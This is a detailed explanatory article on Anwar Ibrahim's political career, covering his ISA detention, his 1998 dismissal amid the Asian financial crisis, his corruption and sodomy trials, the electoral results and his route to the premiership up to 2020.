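# Anwar Ibrahim: political career and path to Malaysia's premiership

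## From student leader to deputy prime minister (to September 1998)

Anwar Ibrahim, born in Penang in 1947, is a Malaysian politician who has been prime minister since 24 November 2022. He is also finance minister, president of the People's Justice Party (PKR) and chairman of Pakatan Harapan, the coalition that includes PKR. He started out in a Muslim youth movement, then spent sixteen years in the party that governed Malaysia at the time, rising to deputy prime minister. In September 1998 he lost his offices and his party membership within two days. He later went to prison and led the opposition.

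### Malaysian politics in outline

Malaysia has a parliament on the British model. Voters elect the 222 members of the lower house in single-member districts, so 112 seats make a majority. The king, or Yang di-Pertuan Agong, appoints as prime minister the member he judges most likely to command that majority. His judgement matters mainly when no coalition wins a majority outright.

The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) led every federal government from independence in 1957 until 2018, for most of that time at the head of Barisan Nasional (BN), a coalition that included parties representing the Chinese and Indian minorities. Contests for UMNO's top posts therefore decided who would run the country.

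Malaysia's parties divide along ethnic and religious lines. Malays, almost all of them Muslim, are the majority, and UMNO has long competed for their votes with the Islamic party, PAS. The DAP draws mainly on Chinese and Indian voters. Much of the dispute between the groups concerns the New Economic Policy (NEP), which the government adopted after ethnic riots in 1969. It gave Malays and other indigenous people priority for state contracts, credit and privatised assets.

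### ABIM, Baling and detention without trial

Anwar came to politics through student societies. While studying at the University of Malaya from 1968 to 1971, he led the Malay Language Society and, around the same time, the national union of Muslim students, according to a 2016 column in The Edge Markets by his ally Saifuddin Abdullah. In 1971 he helped found the Malaysian Islamic Youth Movement (ABIM), and later became its president.

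ABIM was part of the *dakwah* ("propagation") movement, which sought to persuade people born Muslim to treat Islam as a whole way of life. ABIM ran kindergartens and schools, criticised the government, and opposed the NEP for its racial bias. This was an unusual position for a Malay organisation, since the policy benefited Malays. In *Patterns of State Interaction with Islamic Movements in Malaysia*, Ahmad Fauzi Abdul Hamid (2007) ranks ABIM as arguably the loudest critic of official policy outside the political parties.

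The protests that led to Anwar's imprisonment began among rubber growers in Baling, a poor district of the northern state of Kedah. In 1974 rubber prices collapsed, bad weather spoiled the harvest and inflation made basic goods unaffordable. Then word spread that hungry villagers had died after eating a poisonous yam. The farmers wanted a higher price for rubber and lower prices for necessities. Free Malaysia Today's *People power 1974* puts the crowd at 1,000 on 19 November and 12,000 two days later, when it was tear-gassed. On 3 December thousands of students rallied in Kuala Lumpur to support the farmers, and by nightfall the police had arrested more than 1,100 of them.

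Police arrested Anwar on 14 December under the Internal Security Act (ISA), a 1960 law that grew out of the fight against communist insurgents. It let the home minister detain a person without trial for two years at a time, renewable without limit. Anwar spent 20 months in the Kamunting camp by some accounts and about two years by others.

Anwar has always said he was detained for defending the poor. He repeated this in Baling as prime minister in September 2025, joking about his "two-year leave of absence", according to Bernama's *Baling Demonstration* (2025). *Anwar must speak truth about the 1974 Baling demos* (Al Fateh, 2025), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a police statement from the time that his post in ABIM had nothing to do with the arrest and that he had "stirred up students to hold illegal demonstrations". The two accounts do not really conflict, since Anwar is explaining his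 motive and the police were describing what he did. Because he was held under the ISA, no trial tested whether his actions justified two years in a camp.

Al Fateh has stronger evidence for his claim about the deaths. He relies on a 2011 book by Zainuddin Maidin, whom the newspaper Utusan Melayu had sent to Baling that December. Three doctors at the local hospital told Zainuddin that nobody had starved. His paper was close to the government, so his account warrants some caution, but Free Malaysia Today also calls the deaths alleged. Nobody disputes the poverty, and the doctors said that most villagers were poor.

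Detention did not harm Anwar's career, and Ahmad Fauzi thinks it raised his standing considerably. The government tightened the law on universities to prevent further student protests. Mahathir Mohamad, then education minister, had dared the student leaders to name a single person who had starved. Anwar joined Mahathir's party eight years later.

### Why a critic joined UMNO

Hardly anyone expected Anwar to join UMNO. After his release, ABIM had drawn close to PAS, which left the ruling coalition in 1977. In the 1978 election, ABIM activists campaigned for PAS and several former ABIM leaders stood as its candidates. When the government amended the Societies Act in 1981 to restrict which organisations could comment on public policy, ABIM coordinated the protest. The president of PAS was courting Anwar, who had already turned down a cabinet post from an earlier prime minister and had once compared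 UMNO to a septic tank that nobody could clean from the inside.

The government had changed leaders in July 1981, when Mahathir became prime minister. He and Anwar had kept in touch since 1969, when both opposed the country's first prime minister. Ahmad Fauzi lists several reasons Anwar gave for joining the governing party: the friendship, Mahathir's policies on Islam, poverty and corruption, the divisions inside PAS, and the belief that he would get more done there. Ismail al-Faruqi, a Palestinian-American scholar of Islam, had also advised him to join. Anwar's defenders in ABIM went further and spoke of a long-term plan to Islamise the state from within.

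PAS called Anwar a renegade who had sold out. He had not consulted ABIM's other leaders, and a hostile faction within the movement thought he had walked into a trap, because one of his first jobs was to head UMNO's election campaign against PAS. Many in that faction drifted into PAS. They could point to the precedent of Sanusi Junid, ABIM's first vice-president, who had moved to UMNO some years before over Anwar's objections and then, as deputy home minister, had taken charge of the Societies Act amendments that ABIM fought.

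There is some evidence for both sides. After Anwar joined UMNO, the government introduced Islamic banking and insurance, and later raised the standing of the sharia courts. But Mahathir had his own motive for these policies, which was to outbid PAS, and Ahmad Fauzi suspects that people exaggerate Anwar's role in shaping them, though his presence made them more credible. UMNO's gain is clearer, because recruiting Anwar broke up the alliance between ABIM and PAS and removed one of the government's most dangerous critics. "Co-optation" fairly describes what UMNO was doing, but it does not settle what Anwar meant to do once inside, and some of what he said he wanted did come about.

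### Minister and heir apparent

In the 1982 election Anwar won Permatang Pauh, a Penang seat that covered part of the constituency his father had once held for UMNO. He became a deputy minister responsible for Islamic affairs, then minister of culture, youth and sports in 1983, of agriculture in 1984 and of education in 1986.

Anwar's record as education minister is still disputed. He revised the school curriculum and changed the official name of the national language from Bahasa Malaysia ("Malaysian") to Bahasa Melayu ("Malay"), which ties it to one ethnic group; a later government changed it back in 2007. From 1988 he was also president of the International Islamic University. Some analysts and politicians trace the growth of religious conservatism among Malays to the Islamisation of schools in those years, and Zaid Ibrahim, a former law minister, has called Anwar an "Islamist". The charge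 is plausible, but Anwar's share of the responsibility is hard to isolate because Mahathir's whole government was promoting Islam at the time and PAS was pushing it to go further.

In 1991 he moved to the finance ministry. By custom, the party's deputy president served as deputy prime minister. In 1993 Anwar beat the veteran Ghafar Baba, who held both posts, for the deputy presidency, and on 1 December he replaced him as deputy prime minister. He spoke of Mahathir as a father, and most people expected him to be the next prime minister. When Mahathir went on leave for two months in May 1997, Anwar served as acting prime minister.

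### The crisis of 1997–98 and the dismissal

The Asian financial crisis began during those two months. Thailand floated its currency on 2 July 1997, and speculators turned to its neighbours. Malaysia's central bank reportedly spent about RM9 billion (over US$3.5 billion) defending the ringgit before giving up in mid-July. By January 1998 the currency had lost almost half its value, and the main share index had fallen from over 1,300 to under 500. These figures come from *Malaysia's Pathway Through Financial Crisis* (Sundaram, 2004), by an economist then at the University of Malaya.

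Mahathir led the first response after he returned. He blamed speculators and wanted to outlaw currency trading. In September the government announced a RM60 billion fund for "selected Malaysians", which investors saw as a rescue of cronies. A RM2.34 billion bailout of Renong, the country's largest conglomerate, which UMNO had once controlled, followed in November. The authorities suspended stock-market rules to allow the deal, at the expense of minority shareholders, and the market fell by a fifth in three days. Sundaram dates Anwar's break with Mahathir's approach to this deal.

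On 3 December, with Mahathir away, the cabinet backed a different course. The 18% cut in government spending, usually remembered as Anwar's, was a compromise between the 10% he had been considering and the 20% suggested by Daim Zainuddin, a former finance minister and confidant of Mahathir. Anwar also deferred large projects and cut ministers' pay. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 8.7% to 11% by February, and banks had to class a loan as bad after three months of arrears instead of six. Anwar said of companies in trouble, "There is no question of any bailout." The package closely resembled the programmes that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was attaching to its loans elsewhere in the region, though Malaysia never borrowed from the IMF.

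Sundaram judged that it deepened the slump, and Anwar seems to have reached the same view. By May 1998 he was raising spending on food production, small businesses and credit for the poor, and loosening the rules on bank reserves. So by the summer both men wanted to revive demand, but they still disagreed about how. Mahathir favoured controls on currency and capital, which Anwar had ruled out (Kaplan and Rodrik, 2002, *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*). Even on controls they differed less than it seemed, because Malaysia had restricted capital inflows for half a year in 1994, when Anwar was finance minister.

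By then the quarrel was no longer only about economics. Protests against "corruption, cronyism and nepotism" forced out President Suharto of Indonesia on 21 May 1998, and Anwar had attacked all three in a speech earlier that month. At UMNO's annual assembly in June, the head of its youth wing, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, then an ally of Anwar and now his deputy prime minister, raised the issues of cronyism and nepotism in a thinly veiled attack on Mahathir. Delegates received copies of a book, *50 Arguments Why Anwar Shouldn't Be Prime Minister*, which accused Anwar of corruption and sexual misconduct. He obtained an injunction against it and sued the author. At the end of June, Mahathir brought Daim into the cabinet to work on an alternative economic policy.

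Sundaram doubts that Anwar was plotting to take over. Anwar later claimed responsibility for Zahid's speech, but there are signs that he had toned it down. Daim himself said that Anwar had asked him in 1995 and again in 1997 to help talk Mahathir out of retiring. Mahathir probably still feared a plot.

On 1 September the government imposed capital controls. They shut the offshore ringgit market, mainly in Singapore, and barred foreigners from taking the proceeds of share sales out of Malaysia for a year. Long-term direct investment was exempt. On 2 September the government fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar. Hours later Mahathir dismissed Anwar from the cabinet, and the next day UMNO expelled him. The stated ground was sexual misconduct. He was later arrested and tried.

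### Was Anwar's policy the sounder one?

Mahathir's supporters later blamed Anwar's austerity for the recession of 1998, when the economy shrank by 7.5%, and credited the capital controls for the recovery of 1999, when it grew by 5.4%. Anwar told the online news outlet Malaysiakini that the argument had been about bailing out cronies, never about being for or against the IMF, and that the controls had served to shield those cronies.

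Kaplan and Rodrik tried to measure what the controls did. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in Malaysia's performance and subtracts the change in a comparable country, here mostly South Korea, which had gone to the IMF:

effect = (Malaysia after − Malaysia before) − (Korea after − Korea before)

Comparisons of Malaysia and Korea usually start in September 1998 for both countries. But Korea had called in the IMF in November 1997 and was already recovering, so Kaplan and Rodrik compare Malaysia's first year under capital controls with Korea's first year under its IMF programme. They also adjust for outside conditions such as American interest rates. Changing the start date reverses most of the results.

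| Malaysia compared with South Korea | Clock starts with each country's own policy | Clock starts in September 1998 for both |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | +5.7 points | −7.5 points |
| Industrial output growth | +5.2 points | −16.7 points |
| Manufacturing employment | +19.1% | +18.4% |
| Real wages | +10.8% | +6.7% |
| Share prices | +22.3% | −11.0% (not significant) |
| Interest rates | −3.9 points | +4.9 points |
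| Inflation | −1.8 points | +2.4 points |

In the main reply, *Malaysia's Crisis*, Dornbusch (2002) disputes the claim that Malaysia was still in acute crisis that September. Kaplan and Rodrik put offshore interest rates on the ringgit, a gauge of speculation against it, at 20% to 40% just before the controls. Dornbusch's daily data show these rates falling to around 10% in August, then jumping to 28% on the day the controls began. He adds that Malaysia should have done better than Korea even without the controls, because its short-term foreign debt in 1996 was 41% of its reserves, compared with 193% for Korea. He calls the costs and benefits of the controls ambiguous and concedes that he can find no obvious damage from them. Liliana Rojas-Suarez, in a comment printed with Kaplan and Rodrik's chapter, blames Malaysia's 1994 controls for driving ringgit trading offshore, where speculators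 could later gain access to it.

The dispute over offshore rates is factual, and Dornbusch may well be right that the panic was fading. But the real economy had not recovered. GDP shrank by about 11.5% in the third quarter of 1998, most of which fell before the controls, and Malaysian industry did not bottom out until January 1999, six months after Korea's. *The Malaysian Capital Controls*, a set of slides by the economist Prema-chandra Athukorala, argues that the controls had a purpose even if the panic was over, because they let Malaysia cut interest rates without sending money to Singapore. *Malaysian Capital Controls Macroeconomics and Institutions*, an IMF paper by Tamirisa, Johnson and Kochhar, finds neither major benefits nor major costs.

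None of this justifies the austerity of December 1997. Kaplan and Rodrik consider whether it was about to work when Anwar fell from office, and they find almost no sign that it was. The comparison also can't be used to judge the policy he was following by May 1998, because it is with an IMF programme and he had moved away from that kind of policy.

He has better support on bailouts. *Cronyism and capital controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2002) compares the share prices of 424 Malaysian firms, allowing for size, debt and industry. It uses a book finished before the crisis to identify firms whose officers or main shareholders were close to leading politicians, chiefly Mahathir, Daim and Anwar. These connected firms lost an estimated $60 billion in value between July 1997 and August 1998, and about 9% of that, or $5.4 billion, reflected the falling value of their connections. In September 1998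 the firms close to Mahathir gained about $5 billion, of which roughly 32%, or $1.6 billion, came from their connections, while firms tied to Anwar had no such gain from theirs.

Sundaram objects that these gains came within a month, before the government could have handed out much support, so they reflect what investors expected more than what firms received. That seems right. The study also cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of the dismissal a day later. But investors bet money that Mahathir's friends would benefit from the two combined, which is close to what Anwar alleged.

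Anwar was himself part of the system he was criticising. He had friends in business, including a former schoolmate with an interest in a listed company, Setron, and Johnson and Mitton found no sign that a tie to Mahathir was worth more than a tie to Anwar before the crisis. In the year after Anwar's dismissal, firms close to Mahathir took over those close to Anwar, or their owners switched to Mahathir's side.

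## Prison, protest and a new opposition party (1998–2015)

After his dismissal, Anwar toured the country for eighteen days in September 1998, speaking about justice, cronyism and corruption. A meeting in the north on 12 September reportedly drew more than 40,000 people, according to Human Rights Watch. His supporters took the name of their movement, Reformasi ("reform"), from the Indonesian protests that had just brought down Suharto. On 20 September Anwar led about 35,000 people through Kuala Lumpur and called on Mahathir to resign. That night police armed with assault rifles and tear gas arrested him at home.

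### Detention and the police chief's assault

The police first told Anwar that he would face a criminal charge, then, a few hours later, that they were holding him under the ISA. By the end of the month they had detained 16 of his associates under the same law, including Zahid and the president of ABIM. Amnesty International noted in a September 1999 report that these associates had a possible following in UMNO and the Muslim youth movement. It counted at least 27 ISA arrests besides Anwar's by early 1999. All 27 left ISA detention within 60 days, the period the law allowed for interrogation, but some then faced ordinary charges.

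On the night of the arrest, Abdul Rahim Noor, the national police chief, beat Anwar, who was handcuffed and blindfolded in his cell. Rahim then told the public that Anwar was "safe and sound". Five days later Anwar appeared in court with a black eye. Mahathir suggested that Anwar might have injured himself, but a forensic expert told a royal commission that this was impossible, and Rahim admitted the assault. He had already resigned, and a court later jailed him for two months. A former senior detective, Ramli Yusuff, has since testified that officials asked him in 1998 to arrange a false medical report blaming Anwar for the injury, and that he refused. His testimony appears in a resolution by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2016), the world body of national parliaments.

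Amnesty thought the affair had shaken people who used to accept limits on their rights in exchange for stability and growth, because if the police could do this to a deputy prime minister, nobody else was safe. The protesters had different aims. Former UMNO members marched with human rights groups and supporters of PAS and the DAP. Many demanded the repeal of the ISA, while others wanted more Islamic government. The big street protests had mostly faded by mid-November 1998, though they returned around each verdict in Anwar's trials.

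### The first two convictions

Anwar was detained without trial in the 1970s but was still able to enter parliament later. Under Malaysian law, however, a member who is convicted and sentenced to a year in prison or fined RM2,000 loses his seat and cannot stand for election until five years after his release. Three cases against Anwar reached a verdict.

| Case | First verdict | Appeals | Effect on his right to stand |
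|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Guilty, 14 April 1999: six years | Federal Court upheld it in July 2002 and refused to reopen it on 15 September 2004 | Lost his seat; barred until 14 April 2008 |
| First sodomy case | Guilty, 8 August 2000: nine more years | Court of Appeal upheld it on 18 April 2003; Federal Court overturned it on 2 September 2004 | None once overturned |
| Second sodomy case | Not guilty, 9 January 2012 | Court of Appeal convicted him on 7 March 2014: five years; Federal Court upheld this on 10 February 2015 | Could not stand in Kajang in 2014; lost his seat in 2015; barred for five years after release |

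Anwar's second sentence came sixteen months after the first, on the same date as Amnesty International's *Malaysia* (2000), a statement condemning it. Some accounts put the sentence two months after the first, but that is roughly when the second trial began.

In the corruption case, prosecutors said that Anwar had used his office to make the police obtain retractions from people who had accused him of sexual misconduct. They presented extensive evidence to prove that the accusations were true. At the end of their case they amended the charges, and the judge, Augustine Paul, struck all of that evidence from the record, although both sides objected. By then the public had heard it, and the defence had lost its chance to rebut it. Amnesty International considered the trial unfair and Anwar a prisoner of conscience.

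Paul also sentenced one of Anwar's lawyers, Zainur Zakaria, to three months in prison for contempt. Zainur had filed an affidavit accusing the prosecutors of pressing a friend of Anwar to testify against him when the friend faced a possible death sentence for possessing bullets without a permit. The Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, later severely criticised Paul, saying that he seemed to be "acting as counsel for the two prosecutors" (quoted in *Anwar, Sodomy and Freedom*, a 2005 opinion article on the Malaysian Bar's website). Yet the same court unanimously upheld Anwar's own conviction (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Deputy Leader Loses Corruption Case Appeal*, 2002). When he tried to reopen the case two years later, the judges found no fraud, suppressed evidence or new evidence to justify it (AsiaNews, *Federal Court dismisses Anwar's corruption appeal*, 2004).

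The prosecution's case in the second trial was weaker still. Sodomy is a crime in Malaysia even between consenting adults. The main witness was a former driver for Anwar's family. The prosecution first dated the offence to May 1994, then to May 1992, when the building where it allegedly happened was still under construction, and finally to some night between January and March 1993. The other main evidence was a confession by Anwar's adopted brother and co-defendant, Sukma Darmawan, who said that the police had stripped, struck and threatened him to get it. The High Court judge ruled that the confession was voluntary and called the driver "as solid as the Rock of Gibraltar". Anwar's parting words to the judge were "See you in 2014", the year in which the two sentences together would end (CBS News' *Malaysia's Ex-Deputy PM Convicted*).

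The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a Geneva-based body of judges and lawyers, objected to the changes of date, the refusal to hear some defence witnesses and the judge's apparent partiality (ICJ's *Malaysia* (2000)). In 2004 two of the three judges on the Federal Court panel rejected the driver's evidence and the confession. Anwar had already finished the corruption sentence, so he left prison that day.

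Amnesty International's *Malaysia* (2004) welcomed the ruling as a milestone in restoring confidence in the rule of law. Anwar gave some credit to Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, who had succeeded Mahathir in 2003, for not interfering with the judges (The Independent's *Anwar Ibrahim freed in dramatic court ruling*). The Malaysian Bar article is more sceptical, pointing out that five judges across the three courts had voted to convict and only two to acquit, and that Anwar was released when his party was down to a single seat and Mahathir had retired. The ruling may well have been convenient for the government, but the problem with the dates had been obvious since the trial.

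Anwar was free but could not stand for election until April 2008 because his corruption conviction still disqualified him. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which generally supported him, declined in 2007 to recommend a royal pardon for that conviction, Malaysiakini reported.

### A party with his wife as president

Keadilan, the National Justice Party, grew out of a reform group called Adil that Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, led after his arrest. Adil's members could not get it registered as a party, so they joined a small, already registered Islamic party and relaunched it as Keadilan in April 1999, the month of Anwar's first conviction. In August 2003 it merged with Parti Rakyat Malaysia, an older socialist party, to form PKR.

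Anwar was in custody for all of this, so he did not found either party in the ordinary sense. Wan Azizah and her colleagues did the organising, and she was president until November 2018. But he had named her as leader of the movement before his arrest, and it campaigned mainly for his release. He could not have been president himself at first, because his conviction disqualified him from party office as well as from parliament. After his release he was officially an "adviser", though people treated him as the leader.

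The ban on office expired in April 2008, so it does not explain why Anwar had not taken over as party president by the time he went back to prison in February 2015. He may have held back because he faced new criminal charges from August 2008, and another conviction would have cost him the presidency. The arrangement gave the party a president whom the courts had not disqualified and who could hold Anwar's parliamentary seat for him. It also made it easy for his opponents to allege nepotism, which Reformasi had protested against.

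Keadilan's early results were poor. It fought the 1999 election in an alliance with PAS, the DAP and Parti Rakyat Malaysia, but the DAP left in 2001, and Keadilan won only one seat in 2004. After leaving prison, Anwar taught at Oxford, Johns Hopkins and Georgetown. He also attacked the NEP, as ABIM had done in the 1970s, and in November 2007 he helped lead a mass rally in Kuala Lumpur for fair elections.

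### The 2008 breakthrough and the missed deadline

The government held the next general election on 8 March 2008, five weeks before Anwar's ban expired. Critics said it had chosen the date to keep him out. BN won again but fell from 198 seats to 140 and lost its two-thirds majority. The opposition took 82 seats and five states. PKR went from one seat to 31 and became the largest opposition party in parliament. In April it formed a lasting alliance, Pakatan Rakyat, with PAS and the DAP.

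Wan Azizah gave up her Permatang Pauh seat so that her husband could stand there. Before the by-election, a former aide, Saiful Bukhari Azlan, accused Anwar of sodomy, and prosecutors charged him on 6 August. The case did him no visible harm with voters, and on 26 August he won 31,195 votes to BN's 15,524. Two days later he returned to parliament as leader of the opposition.

Anwar was already trying to become prime minister without another election. The opposition was 30 seats short of a majority, so he needed 30 BN members to change sides. He claimed to have them and promised a new government by 16 September, but the date passed without one. Abdullah said the 30 defectors did not exist, and in late October Anwar admitted his alliance was running out of options. The failure damaged his credibility. The plan was also odd for someone campaigning for fair elections, because it would have replaced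 a government that had won most of the votes six months earlier.

In 2010 Anwar damaged himself again with a claim about "1Malaysia", the national unity slogan of the new prime minister, Najib Razak. He said he had documents linking it to "One Israel", the name of a former Israeli electoral alliance, through APCO, an American public relations firm employed by Najib's government. He also suggested that Jews controlled APCO and were using it to steer Malaysian foreign policy for the United States. APCO and the government denied it. On 22 April parliament censured him and referred him to its disciplinary committee. He later produced two documents on the APCO link, but a link between the slogan and the firm would not show that anyone was directing Malaysia's foreign policy. The claim was a conspiracy theory about Jews, and it is hard to reconcile with his reputation abroad as a liberal.

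### 2013: more votes, fewer seats

Anwar led Pakatan Rakyat into the election of 5 May 2013, and it won more votes than BN. It still lost by 44 seats.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Seats | Share of seats | Votes per seat won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN, 2008 | 4,082,371 | 51.4% | 140 | 63.1% | 29,160 |
| Opposition, 2008 | 3,768,222 | 47.4% | 82 | 36.9% | 45,954 |
| BN, 2013 | 5,237,678 | 47.4% | 133 | 59.9% | 39,381 |
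| Pakatan Rakyat, 2013 | 5,624,319 | 50.9% | 89 | 40.1% | 63,195 |

If seats had been allocated in proportion to votes, Pakatan Rakyat's 50.9% of the vote would have given it 113 of the 222 seats, one more than it needed to govern. Instead, it received about 1.6 times as many votes per seat won as Barisan Nasional.

When districts differ in size, a party can win more seats than its rival with fewer votes. Suppose a country has two districts with 20,000 voters each and one with 80,000. One party wins each small district by 11,000 votes to 9,000 and loses the large one by 45,000 to 35,000. It wins two seats with 57,000 votes, while its rival wins one seat with 63,000. In Malaysia, BN was strongest in small rural districts and the opposition in large urban ones. A party also wastes votes when it wins districts by huge margins, and national totals can't separate this effect from that of district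 size. The same thing happened in Perak's state election that day, where Pakatan Rakyat won 55% of the vote but lost by 31 seats to 28.

Anwar blamed fraud and refused to concede. About 120,000 people joined a protest rally three days later, and his side challenged the results in more than 30 seats, but the courts dismissed the petitions on technical grounds. The electoral map seems to have mattered more than any cheating on the day. In 2008, when BN won most of the votes and the result was less disputed, the opposition needed about 1.58 votes to match each BN vote, almost the same disadvantage as in 2013. Anwar had said before the 2013 vote that he would go back to teaching if he lost, but he stayed on as opposition leader.

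### The Kajang plan

After failing to win the federal government, PKR's strategists turned to Selangor, the richest and most populous state, which the opposition had governed since 2008. Its chief minister, Khalid Ibrahim, was a PKR member, but Anwar's circle disliked a water deal he had made with the federal government. Rafizi Ramli, the party's strategy director, devised a plan to replace Khalid with Anwar and called it a "game changer" for winning power nationally. On 27 January 2014 the state assembly member for Kajang resigned so that Anwar could enter the assembly.

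The Court of Appeal was due in April to hear the government's appeal against Anwar's acquittal. It moved the hearing to 6 and 7 March, just before nominations closed for the Kajang seat, and convicted him on the second day. The judges sentenced him that evening after a one-hour recess, refusing his lawyers time to prepare a plea for leniency, according to Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia* (2015). Because Anwar could no longer stand for the seat, Wan Azizah ran in his place and won.

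PKR expelled Khalid in August, and he offered his resignation soon afterwards. The sultan of Selangor, who appoints the chief minister, asked for three names, but PKR and the DAP offered only Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah. Their ally PAS sent three names, and on 23 September the sultan chose Azmin Ali, PKR's deputy president, from that list. The plan had removed Khalid but failed to install either Anwar or Wan Azizah. It had also set PAS against its partners and given Najib grounds to accuse PKR of nepotism. Most analysts judged it a failure, and PKR seems to have gained little from replacing one of its own chief ministers with another.

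### The second conviction and the dispute over it

The High Court acquitted Anwar in 2012 because the DNA samples might have been contaminated, which left only the accuser's uncorroborated word. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had failed to evaluate the government chemist's evidence properly. In February 2015 five Federal Court judges agreed, finding "overwhelming evidence" of guilt and rejecting the defence's claim of a political conspiracy (DW's *Top Malaysia court upholds Anwar sodomy verdict* (2015)). The prime minister's office said that an individual, not the government, had brought the case, and that Malaysia's courts were independent and had often ruled against senior government figures (the Inquirer's *Malaysia top court upholds Anwar's sodomy conviction*).

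The main human rights organisations condemned the judgment. Elizabeth Evatt, a former Australian federal judge who observed the appeals for the ICJ, concluded that the Court of Appeal had required Anwar to prove a credible defence, when he only had to raise a reasonable doubt (ICJ's *Federal Court judgment on Anwar Ibrahim's 'sodomy II' appeal* (2015)). Human Rights Watch called the prosecution politically motivated and pointed out that the law had rarely been used, by one count only seven times since 1938, while this was the fourth charge against Anwar. Amnesty International Ireland's director called the judgment "deplorable" (*Malaysia* (2015)). A United Nations panel on arbitrary detention asked for his release that September, and the IPU later called his conviction "untenable".

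These organisations also object to the law itself and would have opposed a conviction even on perfect evidence, so their objection does not show whether the evidence was good. Evatt's point about the burden of proof and the High Court's doubt about the samples are relevant to that question. The government replied that a private person made the complaint, which is true, but state prosecutors decided to bring the charge and to appeal against the acquittal. There is strong evidence that they singled Anwar out, but weaker evidence that somebody fabricated the case. For example, Anwar's lawyers argued that the prime minister's office responded to the verdict so quickly that it must have known the result in advance, but the office could have prepared a statement for either outcome.

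Anwar went straight to prison at 67. His family asked for a royal pardon, which the Pardons Board refused. In March he lost his seat, which Wan Azizah won back for the party. If he served the full five years, he could not stand again until February 2025, though the IPU put the date as late as July 2027. Pakatan Rakyat broke up within months of his imprisonment. On 14 December 2016 the Federal Court refused to review the conviction (International Business Times' *Malaysia court rejects opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim's final appeal against sodomy conviction*), which left a royal pardon as his only realistic way back into parliament before the ban ended.

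## How he became prime minister and how his coalition has fared (2015–2026)

Anwar's chances of a pardon depended on who governed. For offences committed in Kuala Lumpur, the king grants pardons on the advice of a board that includes the attorney-general and a minister, and under Najib the board had already turned Anwar down. His allies would have to win the next election without him, and they did so with Mahathir, who had dismissed him in 1998.

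### The bargain with Mahathir

In September 2015 PKR, the DAP and Amanah, a party of moderates who had left PAS, formed a new coalition, Pakatan Harapan (PH). Mahathir, by then 90 and long retired, was campaigning against Najib over 1MDB, a state investment fund. American prosecutors say insiders stole about US$4.5 billion from it. Mahathir left UMNO in 2016 and founded a Malay party, Bersatu. That September he went to a Kuala Lumpur courthouse to shake hands with Anwar, whom he had not met for 18 years. Bersatu joined PH the following year.

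Mahathir's party was new and small, and he could not beat Najib without the voters and organisation of PKR and the DAP. Those parties had lost PAS as an ally, and with it much of their reach in rural Malay districts. BN warned voters there that the DAP would dominate any opposition government. That warning was harder to believe about a coalition led by Mahathir, who had promoted Malay business during his 22 years as prime minister. Anwar also needed a government that would support his pardon.

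PH announced the terms in January 2018. Mahathir would be prime minister and Wan Azizah his deputy. The new government would seek a pardon for Anwar at once, and he would later succeed Mahathir. The announcement gave no date for the handover. Shortly after the election, Mahathir said he might stay for one or two years, and Anwar's supporters treated two years as a promise.

### Victory, pardon and Port Dickson

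PH won 113 of the 222 seats on 9 May 2018, and Warisan, its ally in Sabah, added eight. BN fell to 79 and lost power. PH's 45.7% of the vote was less than Pakatan Rakyat had won in 2013 with PAS as a member, but BN's share had dropped much further, to about 34%, and PAS was now running separately. It is hard to say how many votes Mahathir brought to PH, because the 1MDB scandal and an unpopular sales tax were also hurting Najib.

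On 16 May the king, Muhammad V, granted Anwar a full pardon, which lifted the ban on his standing for election. Anwar's petition had argued that his conviction was a miscarriage of justice. The pardon was not an acquittal, and no court has overturned the second sodomy conviction.

He still needed a seat, so in September the PKR member for Port Dickson, a coastal town south of Kuala Lumpur, resigned to make way for him, as the member for Kajang had done in 2014. Critics again complained that the by-election was unnecessary, and BN boycotted it. Anwar won on 13 October with 31,016 votes, 23,560 more than the runner-up. He became PKR's president the next month but did not join the cabinet.

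### The collapse of February 2020

Bersatu had won only 13 of PH's 113 seats, compared with 47 for PKR and 42 for the DAP. By early 2020 it had 26, mostly because MPs had left UMNO to join it. Anwar also had a rival inside PKR, its deputy president Azmin Ali. Azmin, the former chief minister of Selangor, was now Mahathir's economic affairs minister.

PH's leaders met on 21 February 2020 to discuss the succession. Some PKR members wanted Mahathir to leave in May, two years after the election. In a leaked recording, Azmin and Bersatu's youth leader, Syed Saddiq, objected that a fixed date would make Mahathir a lame duck. Anwar gave way and let Mahathir choose the date. A handover was expected after Malaysia hosted the Asia-Pacific summit that November.

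Two days later Azmin's faction gathered at the Sheraton Hotel in Petaling Jaya, outside Kuala Lumpur, and leaders of UMNO and PAS joined them after seeing the king. Malaysians call what followed the "Sheraton Move". On 24 February Bersatu left PH, Azmin and ten other MPs left PKR, and Mahathir resigned. PH had lost 37 MPs, leaving it with 92, 20 short of a majority.

The king, Abdullah of Pahang, interviewed members of parliament over two days to find out whom they supported. PH nominated Anwar on 26 February, after Mahathir proposed a non-party government. Three days later PH switched back to Mahathir to try to stop Muhyiddin Yassin, Bersatu's president. Mahathir published a list of 115 supporters, but some of those named denied backing him. The king had already chosen Muhyiddin, who took office on 1 March leading Perikatan Nasional (PN), an alliance that then included UMNO and PAS.

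Many of the defectors seem to have wanted a government without Anwar and the DAP, whatever Mahathir did. Azmin said he had acted to protect Mahathir from being forced out, but that is hard to reconcile with his support for Muhyiddin a few days later, when Mahathir wanted the job himself. The usual explanation for the collapse is Mahathir's refusal to name a handover date. This certainly weakened Anwar, but Anwar had conceded the point before the defections began. The bargain didn't protect him from the defections because it bound the party leaders, not the individual members whose votes a prime minister needs.

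### The claim of 120 supporters

On 23 September 2020 Anwar announced that he had a "strong, formidable" majority. Zahid, by then UMNO's president, said he had heard that many of his party's members supported Anwar and that he could not stop them. On 13 October Anwar told the king that more than 120 members supported him. The palace said he had given a number but no list of names.

As in 2008, no defectors declared themselves. Anwar could not easily force a confidence vote, because government business comes first in parliament and the speaker never scheduled the opposition's motions of no confidence. The best evidence of each side's support is the budget vote that December, which Muhyiddin won by 111 to 108. Anwar was therefore right that the government was close to losing its majority, but there was no sign that 120 members would vote for him.

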